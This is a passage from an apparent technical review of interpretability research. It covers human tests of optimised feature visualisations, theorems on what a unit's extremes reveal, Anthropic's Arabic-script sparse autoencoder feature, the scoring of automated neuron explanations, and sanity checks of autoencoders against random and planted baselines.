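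In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 had 80 per cent, but ViT-B/32 is further above its new baseline, by about 27 points to ResNet-50's 23. Subtracting the baselines assumes that elimination adds as many points when the strong references are informative as when they are not, which may not be true. Even so, a three-point lead is too small to rank two networks whose baselines differ by six points.

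The difference between photographs and optimised images is better supported. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants did nine points better with photographs even when they saw only one strongly activating image, so they could not have answered by elimination. The gap grew to 19 points when they also saw weakly activating images and more images of each kind, and elimination may account for part of that increase.

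Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature was active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how closely the descriptions agreed. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers.

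Each click received a score based on a heat map of the feature's activation. Features differ in how much of a photograph they cover, so the researchers gave the map's average value a score of 50. Suppose a feature is active in one small area, so that 80 per cent of the map lies below the average. A click at the 90th percentile is halfway from the average's percentile to the 100th, and scores 75. For a more diffuse feature with its average at the 50th percentile, a click at the same percentile scores 90.

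| Network | Training | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

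ViT-B, which is the same size as the last four networks, did best on both tasks. Performance on other visual tasks did not predict which networks were easier to interpret, but networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to do better. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest score for location and the least agreement. Confidence in a reading is therefore poor evidence that it is correct, at least when comparing networks.

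The heat map only estimates where a feature is active, but the broad order stayed the same when the researchers used a different kind of map. Participants always saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heat maps together, so the study compares networks but can't show how much the optimised image contributed.

Tests of newer visualisation methods often don't measure whether the images help predict how a network responds to photographs. In a blind comparison in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models rated sets of images for 100 sparse autoencoder features. They gave EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, higher scores than MACO for how clearly the images shared a meaning, but they did not have to predict a feature's response to a photograph. The results from DINOv2 suggest that people can form a clear impression of a feature and still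 predict its responses wrongly, so clarity and prediction need separate tests.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

People might predict badly because they misread a visualisation, even if the network responds to it much as it does to a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed people from the test and compared the network's activations for the two kinds of image. They likened their method to the sanity checks for saliency maps.

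They worked with the output classes of Inception-V1, because there is no doubt what an output unit for cats should respond to. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should produce activations similar to those of cat photographs in earlier layers too. The researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. For each layer they computed three average rank correlations: between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between optimised images and photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the results:

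scaled similarity = (r_optimised − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means that the optimised image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as photographs of flowers or aeroplanes do. If the correlation is 0.50 within a class, 0.30 between classes and 0.32 for the optimised image, the scaled similarity is (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1.

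The scaled similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from a photograph in its colours and fine textures, and so produce different activations in early layers. But the low scores continued into middle layers, which the 2017 article describes as responding to parts of objects. The rise near the end is also weaker evidence of similar processing than it appears, because the search was designed to raise the class score, and similar activations late in a network can result from different ones earlier on.

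A reviewer suggested that the images might fail only because they are unlike the training data. The researchers repeated the analysis with baseline photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside those classes. If unfamiliarity alone caused the low similarities, photographs of the same class in these collections should also have had little in common. They resembled each other much more than the optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain the result, though optimised images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

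Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process photographs. This conclusion is stronger than their results support, because both correlations that define the scale are between photographs. Photographs share properties, such as natural lighting or a sharp object against a background, that optimised images largely lack. Suppose an optimised cat image has a correlation of 0.30 with cat photographs, the same as between photographs of different classes, so it scores 0. If its correlation with photographs of other classes is only 0.20, the image still has something specific to cats. The three comparisons do not rule this out, but a fourth, between optimised images and photographs of other classes, would settle it.

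A failure shows that the network reaches a high class score by a different route for the optimised image than for photographs, so researchers shouldn't use the image to trace how the network builds up its answer from layer to layer. The image may still help them predict activations, since people reached 82 per cent accuracy with such images, although for units inside the network rather than output classes. The failure applies only to Inception-V1 and one method of making images.

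Passing the check would establish less than failing it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow plays no part in the unit's response. Photographs that strongly activate a unit also pass, because they are photographs, and they can mislead in the same way.

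The same paper shows that someone who controls a network can make its optimised images misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged.

### Two functions with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues proved a mathematical result that parallels the fall in accuracy on less extreme photographs. An optimised image approximates the input that activates a unit most, and reversing the search approximates the input that activates it least. They showed that, without further knowledge of the unit, these two inputs do not determine its activation on any other kind of input.

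For example, let x be the share of a picture covered in fur, from 0 to 1, and suppose two units respond to it as follows:

| Share of fur, x | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Activation of unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below 0.2 both activations stay at 0, and above 0.8 both stay at 1. A search that returned the pictures with 20 and 80 per cent fur would give identical results for the two units, with a lowest activation of 0 and a highest of 1. Yet a picture that is half fur leaves unit A silent and activates unit B fully. (Each unit reaches its extremes at several points, but tilting the flat parts very slightly would make the extremes unique without changing the example.)

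Someone who has only the two extremes can't do better than guess 0.5 for the half-fur picture, which is wrong by 0.5 for both units. A guess of 0 is exactly right for unit A and wrong by 1 for unit B. In general, if two functions differ by D at some point, any single guess must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. The theorem extends this to every possible way of reading the images:

largest error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

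For any unit and any method of predicting its activations from its extremes, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the predictions are off by at least half the gap between the highest and lowest activations. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than that, so the images guarantee no improvement over a rule that ignores what they show. A second theorem shows that they can't even guarantee correct predictions of whether an activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

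The results hold even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network, or that it always moves in one direction, as both units in the table do. For convex functions, which can't bulge upwards between two points, the guaranteed error is still at least a quarter of the range. But if the researcher knew that a unit's activation depended on one number and followed a straight line, its two extremes would determine every value in between. Knowing a strict enough limit on how quickly the activation can change also helps.

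The argument applies whenever a researcher knows only a function's extremes, however they were obtained, so it covers photographs as well. Two functions can agree at their five or ten highest points and differ nearby. The theorem therefore can't explain why people do better with photographs than with optimised images.

### Trained networks and combined evidence

Trained networks, however, are not arbitrary functions. The theorem shows that every unit has some misleading counterpart, but not that training often produces one. People did beat chance with optimised images, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that this result does not contradict the theorem. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple, so training could plausibly produce something like them, but they leave open how often it does.

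Some evidence suggests that real units do have helpful structure. Geirhos and colleagues compared human interpretability scores for 84 units with how much each unit's gradient changed direction at the start of a search from a photograph. Units whose gradients turned less were easier to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36), as expected if nearly straight functions are easier to predict from their extremes. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the relationship weakened when they included the whole search and was absent when they used another measure of straightness.

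The experiments with less extreme photographs are more direct evidence, because they test units in trained networks. If it were easy to infer how these units respond between their extremes, people should have done almost as well with photographs at the 99th percentile as with the top ones. They didn't, and with optimised images they did little better than chance. So the reply is correct about the theorem, but it doesn't make predictions about ordinary activations reliable.

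Another reply is that nobody proposed relying on optimised images alone. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their reading of unit 143 against dataset examples. The criticism is unfair if it treats a single optimised image as their whole method. But they also claimed that optimisation separates causes from things that merely accompany them, and the occlusion experiment tested that claim. Adding optimised images to photographs didn't help there either. Participants scored 67 per cent with the mixed set, the same as with photographs alone. However, each participant had only nine images and a few seconds per trial, whereas a researcher can use an optimised image to decide what to test next.

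Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images for exploratory but not confirmatory work, and always alongside other methods. The work on curve detectors followed this pattern, with photographs and drawings as the later tests. In the fur example, a few pictures with 20 to 80 per cent fur would be enough to distinguish unit A from unit B.

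## An Arabic-script feature: testing explanations in language models

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a feature that responds to Arabic script. A program can check the script of every word in a large body of text, so they tested their explanation across the feature's whole range of activations instead of only at the extremes. Few features respond to such a simple property, and researchers increasingly use other language models to write and test explanations.

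### Encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The *decoder* is the weighted sum of feature directions described earlier, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, which approximates a layer's activations x. The *encoder* computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the list of encoder weights for feature i, and cᵢ sets its threshold. Each direction dᵢ has a length of 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

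loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …) ]

The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the same loss function.

Suppose a layer has two units and an autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The features' encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1.4, 1.4). The third feature has a threshold term of −1.4, and all other constants are zero.

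| Activations of the two units | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | (1, 1) |

The first two features could also rebuild (1, 1) if each had an activation of 1. The error would be the same, but the activations would add up to 2 instead of 1.4, so the penalty is lower when the third feature is active alone. The first feature then stays off even though the first unit is fully active, which matters when researchers measure sensitivity.

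Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on a one-layer language model. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them. In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, 168 still did not activate on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million.

### What a feature display shows

Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A feature display shows the passages whose tokens activate the feature most, along with passages sampled from several lower levels of activation. A histogram shows how common each level is.

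The display also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights approximates how much the feature adds to each token's logit. In a one-layer model, this covers nearly all of the feature's effect, but in a deeper model it leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

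Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such displays, has one for a feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B that a language model labelled "arabic script and symbols". Another display on the site, for a feature from a different autoencoder, shows why the output tokens are worth checking. This second feature most strongly promotes "Arabic" (3.72), "Arab" (2.28) and "Hebrew" (2.17), with "Persian" and "Hindi" further down the list. These are English words, so the feature seems to concern languages and peoples as a topic, and it would be a mistake to call it an Arabic-script feature.

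### Specificity at each level of activation

Bricken and colleagues named their feature A/1/3450: feature 3450 of the autoencoder with 4,096 features, which they trained on model A and called A/1. To test whether it detects Arabic script, they needed a measure of Arabic script that did not depend on the feature. They estimated how much more likely a piece of text s is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

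score = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

They then compared the feature's activations with this score. Arabic script makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The feature's specificity rises from 25 per cent when it is barely active to 98 per cent when its activation is above 5.

About 25 per cent of the weakest activations occur on Arabic script, which is about 190 times its share of the data, so even these activations provide some evidence of Arabic. But the other three-quarters occur on something else, and a researcher who looked only at the top passages would not have known this. Bricken and colleagues weighted the activations by their strength, as in the curve detector study, and found that most of the total came from Arabic script. They concede that their features may not be completely monosemantic and that some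 polysemanticity may be hidden in the low activations.

For other features, too, weak activations were less consistent with the interpretation. The autoencoder may have learned a direction at a slight angle to the correct one. Interference from features with overlapping directions could also cause this.

### Arabic tokens that the feature misses

The feature, A/1/3450, is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of passages, it was inactive on five instances of the Arabic prefix *al-*, which means "the". Another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, was active on exactly those instances. The model splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 is active only on the second token, while a third feature is active on the first.

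Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with the Arabic-script measure. If both were on/off signals, this correlation and the specificity of 81 per cent would imply a sensitivity of about 68 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the real activations vary in strength. "Arabic script" is therefore a good description of what activates the feature, but someone who used the feature alone to find Arabic text would miss much of it.

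### Changing the feature's activation

The feature raises the logits of tokens that help spell Arabic characters and has little effect on most others. To check whether this affects real predictions, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature's contribution from the layer and ran the rest of the model. On an Arabic passage, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts also use.

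They also did the reverse by giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and fixing the feature at the highest activation they had observed. They report that text generated this way matches their interpretations of the features. These effects are stronger evidence that the model uses the feature to write Arabic than the passages are.

### Single units and a second model

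The feature does not seem to be a copy of any single unit in the layer. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 passages that most strongly activated each unit and found Arabic script for only one unit, in a single passage. Of that unit's other passages, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The feature's direction has substantial weights on at least 27 units, and the three largest weights are negative. The unit that best matches the feature's activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small part of that mixture.

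Model B had the same design and training data as model A but started from different random weights. An autoencoder trained on model B had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. It was also more specific at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the off-topic weak activations in model A therefore seem to be accidents of one training run. Bricken and colleagues applied the same tests to three other features:

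| Feature | Correlation with the measure of its property | Correlation with its match in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A figure in the middle column can be low because the measure is inaccurate. For example, the base64 measure also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. The researchers examined cases where the DNA feature and the DNA measure disagreed, and found that the feature was right in all but two, because the measure missed sequences with spaces or punctuation.

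The matches in model B show that the features do not depend on the random starting weights. They are weaker evidence that the features would appear in networks with other designs or training data, though the researchers had earlier found a base64 unit in a different kind of model.

The researchers chose all four features because they were easy to test. To assess typical features, team member Adam Jermyn rated 412 samples from different activation levels of 162 features and units, without knowing which were which. The median score was 0 for units, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for features. The researchers considered any score above 8 quite interpretable.

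### Explanations written by a language model

Rating features by hand takes too long for a model with hundreds of thousands of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain the units of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, in three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 passages with the unit's activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the unit responds to.
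2. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token of a set of passages.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-4 wrote descriptions of all 307,200 units. More than 1,000 of these descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better ones.

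Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its descriptions. It generated possible counterexamples to a description, the researchers measured the unit's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the description to fit the results. The announcement does not give the size of the improvement. It warns that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the description states only a correlation.

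### A description that fits every top text

A description's score depends on the texts used for scoring. Suppose a unit responds to results written as two numbers, such as 2–1, and the five texts that activate it most are all football match reports. GPT-4 describes the unit as responding to "football" and predicts an activation of 10 for any text about football and 0 for everything else.

| Text | Actual activation | Predicted from "football" | Predicted from "results written as two numbers" |
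|---|---|---|---|
| Five reports of football results (the top texts) | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| Five random texts about other subjects | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| An ice hockey result | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| A tennis result | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| A court ruling by 5–4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| A history of football boots | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A plan for a football stadium | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A footballer's biography | 0 | 10 | 0 |

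On the ten top and random texts, the "football" description has a perfect correlation score of 1. On the last six texts, it scores close to −1 because it is wrong about every one. Over all 16 texts it scores 0.41, and the revised description scores 0.97. With only the first ten texts, both descriptions would have scored 1, and the revision would have seemed pointless.

Bricken and colleagues took half of their scoring passages from across the feature's activation range. This would include the hockey, tennis and court texts, on which the unit is moderately active. It probably wouldn't include the history of football boots, because the unit is inactive on that text, and a random sample is unlikely to include it either. Sampling by activation is therefore good at exposing descriptions that are too narrow, but poor at exposing ones that are too broad.

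With this method, Claude, Anthropic's language model, predicted activations significantly better for features than for units. The researchers also gave Claude the descriptions and asked which tokens each feature or unit promotes. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for units, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a useful second check because Claude had written the descriptions from activations alone.

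### High scores for incomplete and vague descriptions

The OpenAI scores used ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They imagine a unit that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The score can reveal the mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share n of all texts contain it, the probability is

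1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", this probability is about 0.5 per cent. The description would therefore get a perfect score more than 99 times out of 100, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

Huang and colleagues then tested 300 of GPT-4's real descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, which the researchers used to measure how often the unit was active when the named property was present. For the reverse test, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the unit, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the description.

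Sensitivity averaged 64 per cent and specificity 50 per cent. (Huang and colleagues call these precision and recall, because they treat the description as the predictor.) One unit described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Descriptions paired with random units were almost always wrong, so GPT-4's descriptions did contain real information. Among the 300 descriptions tested, however, those with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). The scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which makes a strong correlation less likely, but a researcher still couldn't use them to pick the best of these descriptions.

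Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether mozzarella or lasagne counts. If the top texts mention pizza and the random ones don't mention food, the description scores well whether or not it covers those foods, so GPT-4 has no incentive to be precise. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

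They also tested whether the units affect the model's output as described. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a unit represents the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, changing groups of units chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as changing random groups. Groups chosen because their activations matched the relevant words had much larger effects, but no single unit was enough on its own. The Arabic feature did better on this kind of test, though in a far smaller model. This suggests that explaining single units is part of the problem.

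### Closer counterexamples

Since 2023, researchers have tried to find the texts that random sampling misses. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They look for sentences, such as one about the history of football boots, that are similar to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They also write explanations as separate components, so that an explanation can cover a feature with several meanings.

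The research group EleutherAI describes a more direct test, *generation scoring*. A language model writes new texts from the explanation, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature. An explanation that is too broad should score low because many of the new texts will be about topics that don't activate the feature.

Researchers can also find a description's limits by changing a text's form while keeping its meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A program can convert text exactly between the two, so a feature for "diseases and conditions" should respond identically to both versions of a sentence. Some features with labels like this were active on the English, the Russian and one of the Serbian versions but inactive on the other Serbian version. Features failed to activate on the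 subject named in their labels least often in English and most often in Cyrillic Serbian.

A manual check showed that the labels were mostly accurate for the top examples. But like the label for the song neuron in BERT, they were too broad, because they named a subject and left out the feature's dependence on the language or script.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

When a feature fails to activate on a text that fits its description, the description may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some of the texts it seems to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by testing features without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 short texts that activated a feature, asked the model for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

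Most features did well, but among 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B with high scores for interpretability, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Ten texts per feature give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70 per cent would be active on five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would be active on two or fewer only about once in 600 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 23.

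The new texts might also have failed because they were poor imitations. A check for this had people compare 62 of the failed texts with texts that had activated the feature, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, and 83 per cent of the texts that had activated the feature. When Tian and colleagues included automatic descriptions in the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

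The true share of insensitive features may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in the widest autoencoders, which had about a million features.

One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*. Suppose that, in the two-unit example, the first feature represents mathematics and the third represents algebra. An algebra text activates both units, and the penalty favours using the third feature alone, so the mathematics feature is off even though algebra is mathematics. The mathematics feature's top texts would still all be about mathematics. The Arabic feature looks like a similar case, since it is inactive on *al-*, where another Arabic feature is active.

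### Features near the cutoff

Many newer autoencoders have no sparsity penalty. A *TopK* autoencoder gives each feature a score and keeps only the k highest. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features in such autoencoders remain active when a text is paraphrased. They trained autoencoders of three widths on GPT-2, each with three values of k, and measured the sensitivity of features that are active between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time:

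| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept, k | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width of the autoencoder | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The selected features became less reliable as k, the number kept, rose, because scores are more crowded around the cutoff at higher k. If the last feature kept has a score of 3.01 and the first one rejected has 3.00, a slight change of wording can swap them. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1 per cent of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6 per cent.

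Reconstruction improved as k rose, so a researcher who chose an autoencoder by its reconstruction error would have ended up with the least reliable features. Adding a training objective that kept active features ranked above the closest competing features in the paraphrase raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders became wider, whereas width made almost no difference in the paraphrase experiment. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different kinds of autoencoder and different tests, and Tian and colleagues tested autoencoders with up to a million features. A paraphrase is also a harder test for some features than for others, because a feature that represents a particular word should switch off when that word changes. The Arabic feature, which is active on well under 0.5 per cent of tokens, would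 have been too rare for the paraphrase study to include.

### Systems that design their own tests

Several systems from 2026 automate the cycle of guessing, testing and revising explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes FeatureExplainer, an AI agent that generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about features of Gemma 2 2B. *NeuronScope* uses several agents to explain polysemantic units, starting from broad explanations of the texts that activate them most strongly.

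DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), keeps three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it does to the output, and how the two are connected. It chooses which hypothesis to revise and what to test next. For example, it can insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and record which ones activate the feature. This covers single words thoroughly, including ones nobody would think to try, but unless the agent also changes the template, it will miss features that need a whole sentence of context.

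Other researchers use language models to look for cases where an explanation fails. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning. A language model proposes what pattern a feature detects. It then writes texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases reasoning in ways that might leave the feature inactive. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an agent to state what a component computes, which parts of the input it uses and what it contributes later in the computation. If tests refute a hypothesis, the agent must explain why the hypothesis failed before proposing another.

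*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. Once trained, the system can describe new features without collecting any texts, which saves a lot of computing. But the encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder direction alone doesn't show where the feature will fail to activate. These descriptions still need tests like those for the Arabic feature.

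An agent that picks its own tests is doing exploratory work, however many hypotheses it rejects, because it can keep revising its description to fit the texts it has tried. For a confirmatory test, the researchers would have to stop revising the description and give it to a second model that has not seen the earlier texts. The second model would write texts that fit the description and texts that narrowly miss it, and predict the feature's activations on both and on unseen passages from every activation level.

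## Sparse autoencoder features compared with random baselines

A description can predict a feature's activations on new texts even if the language model never learned the feature, so sparse autoencoders need the check that researchers devised for saliency maps. Those researchers randomised the network's weights and found that some maps barely changed. For sparse autoencoders, one group has randomised the language model, and another has randomised part of the autoencoder.

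### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

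| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

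The researchers trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, keeping only the 32 most strongly activated features for each token. They sampled 100 features per autoencoder and used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe each one. They then gave the model the description and passages with some tokens marked, and it judged whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a random correct marking above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

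The scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those for the control. In the paper's examples from the largest model, sixteen features from the trained version scored between 0.625 and 0.993, while five from early layers of the control scored between 0.464 and 0.565, about as good as guessing.

Features of random models are often easy to describe because they respond to a single word. One is active on "trainers", whether the passage is about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or Asics shoes. A description can make such a feature sound more abstract than it is. Another feature is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or things that have authority.

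The scores didn't distinguish good autoencoders from crude ones either. For the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an autoencoder with only twice as many features as the layer had dimensions, and with only four features active at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard autoencoder, but its features got similar interpretability scores.

### How random weights preserve structure in text

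A random layer changes the numbers that represent a word, but in the same way each time. Suppose the embeddings of "small", "tasks" and "trainers" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a random layer turns (a, b) into (2a − b, a + 3b). The embeddings become (2, 1), (−1, 3) and (1, 4). These are still three different directions, so an autoencoder can give each word its own feature. In the control, "small" has a different embedding every time, so no direction represents it.

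The same is true of any property that the embeddings already represent. If x is a sum of a few feature directions, we can write it as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists how active each one is. A layer with weights W then gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so the output is still a sum of a few features. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through small random networks with ReLU units. Autoencoders needed fewer active features to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs. This happened even when the inputs were random noise, so random networks may create some of the sparse structure themselves. The researchers leave open whether preserving sparse structure or creating it matters more in random transformers.

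### Features that cover more than one word

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. For each feature, they added up the activation on each distinct token in its top passages and calculated the entropy of the totals. The entropy is 0 for a feature active only on "trainers" and higher for one active on many different tokens.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control's features also had consistently high entropy but no describable pattern, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with a high interpretability score. One example, from layer 16, scores 0.957. Its top passages are European postal addresses, and it is active on many different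 numbers.

Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction. A feature that responds to the word "bank" only in its financial sense would have an entropy of 0, even though the network needs context to distinguish that sense from a river bank. A random network might also respond to several unrelated words with similar embeddings.

### Looking for features that researchers planted

Nobody knows the right features of a trained language model, so randomising the model can't show whether an autoencoder finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with artificial activations built from known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. The autoencoders also had 3,200 features and used about 20 at a time.

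They used two measures of success. *Explained variance* is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Recovery* measures whether the autoencoder has learned a direction close to each true one, which in their example means a cosine similarity above 0.8. An autoencoder can do well on the first measure and fail completely on the second. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an autoencoder has learned (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild (1, 0) by activating the first two at 0.71 each, and (0, 1) by activating the first and third at 0.71 each. The reconstruction is perfect, but no learned direction has a similarity above 0.71 with a true one.

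The researchers tested TopK and three other kinds of autoencoder. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of features over a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy.

| Kind of autoencoder | Explained variance, equally common features | Recovered | Explained variance, common and rare features | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | – | 99.9% | About 71% | 43% |
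| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none | About 71% | 7–9% |

The 7 to 9 per cent of features that the autoencoders recovered were almost all common ones, so they made up much of what was in the data. In that version of the test, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. At these frequencies, the most common 7 to 9 per cent of features account for 50 to 59 per cent of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. However, a rare feature could still be the one a researcher cares about.

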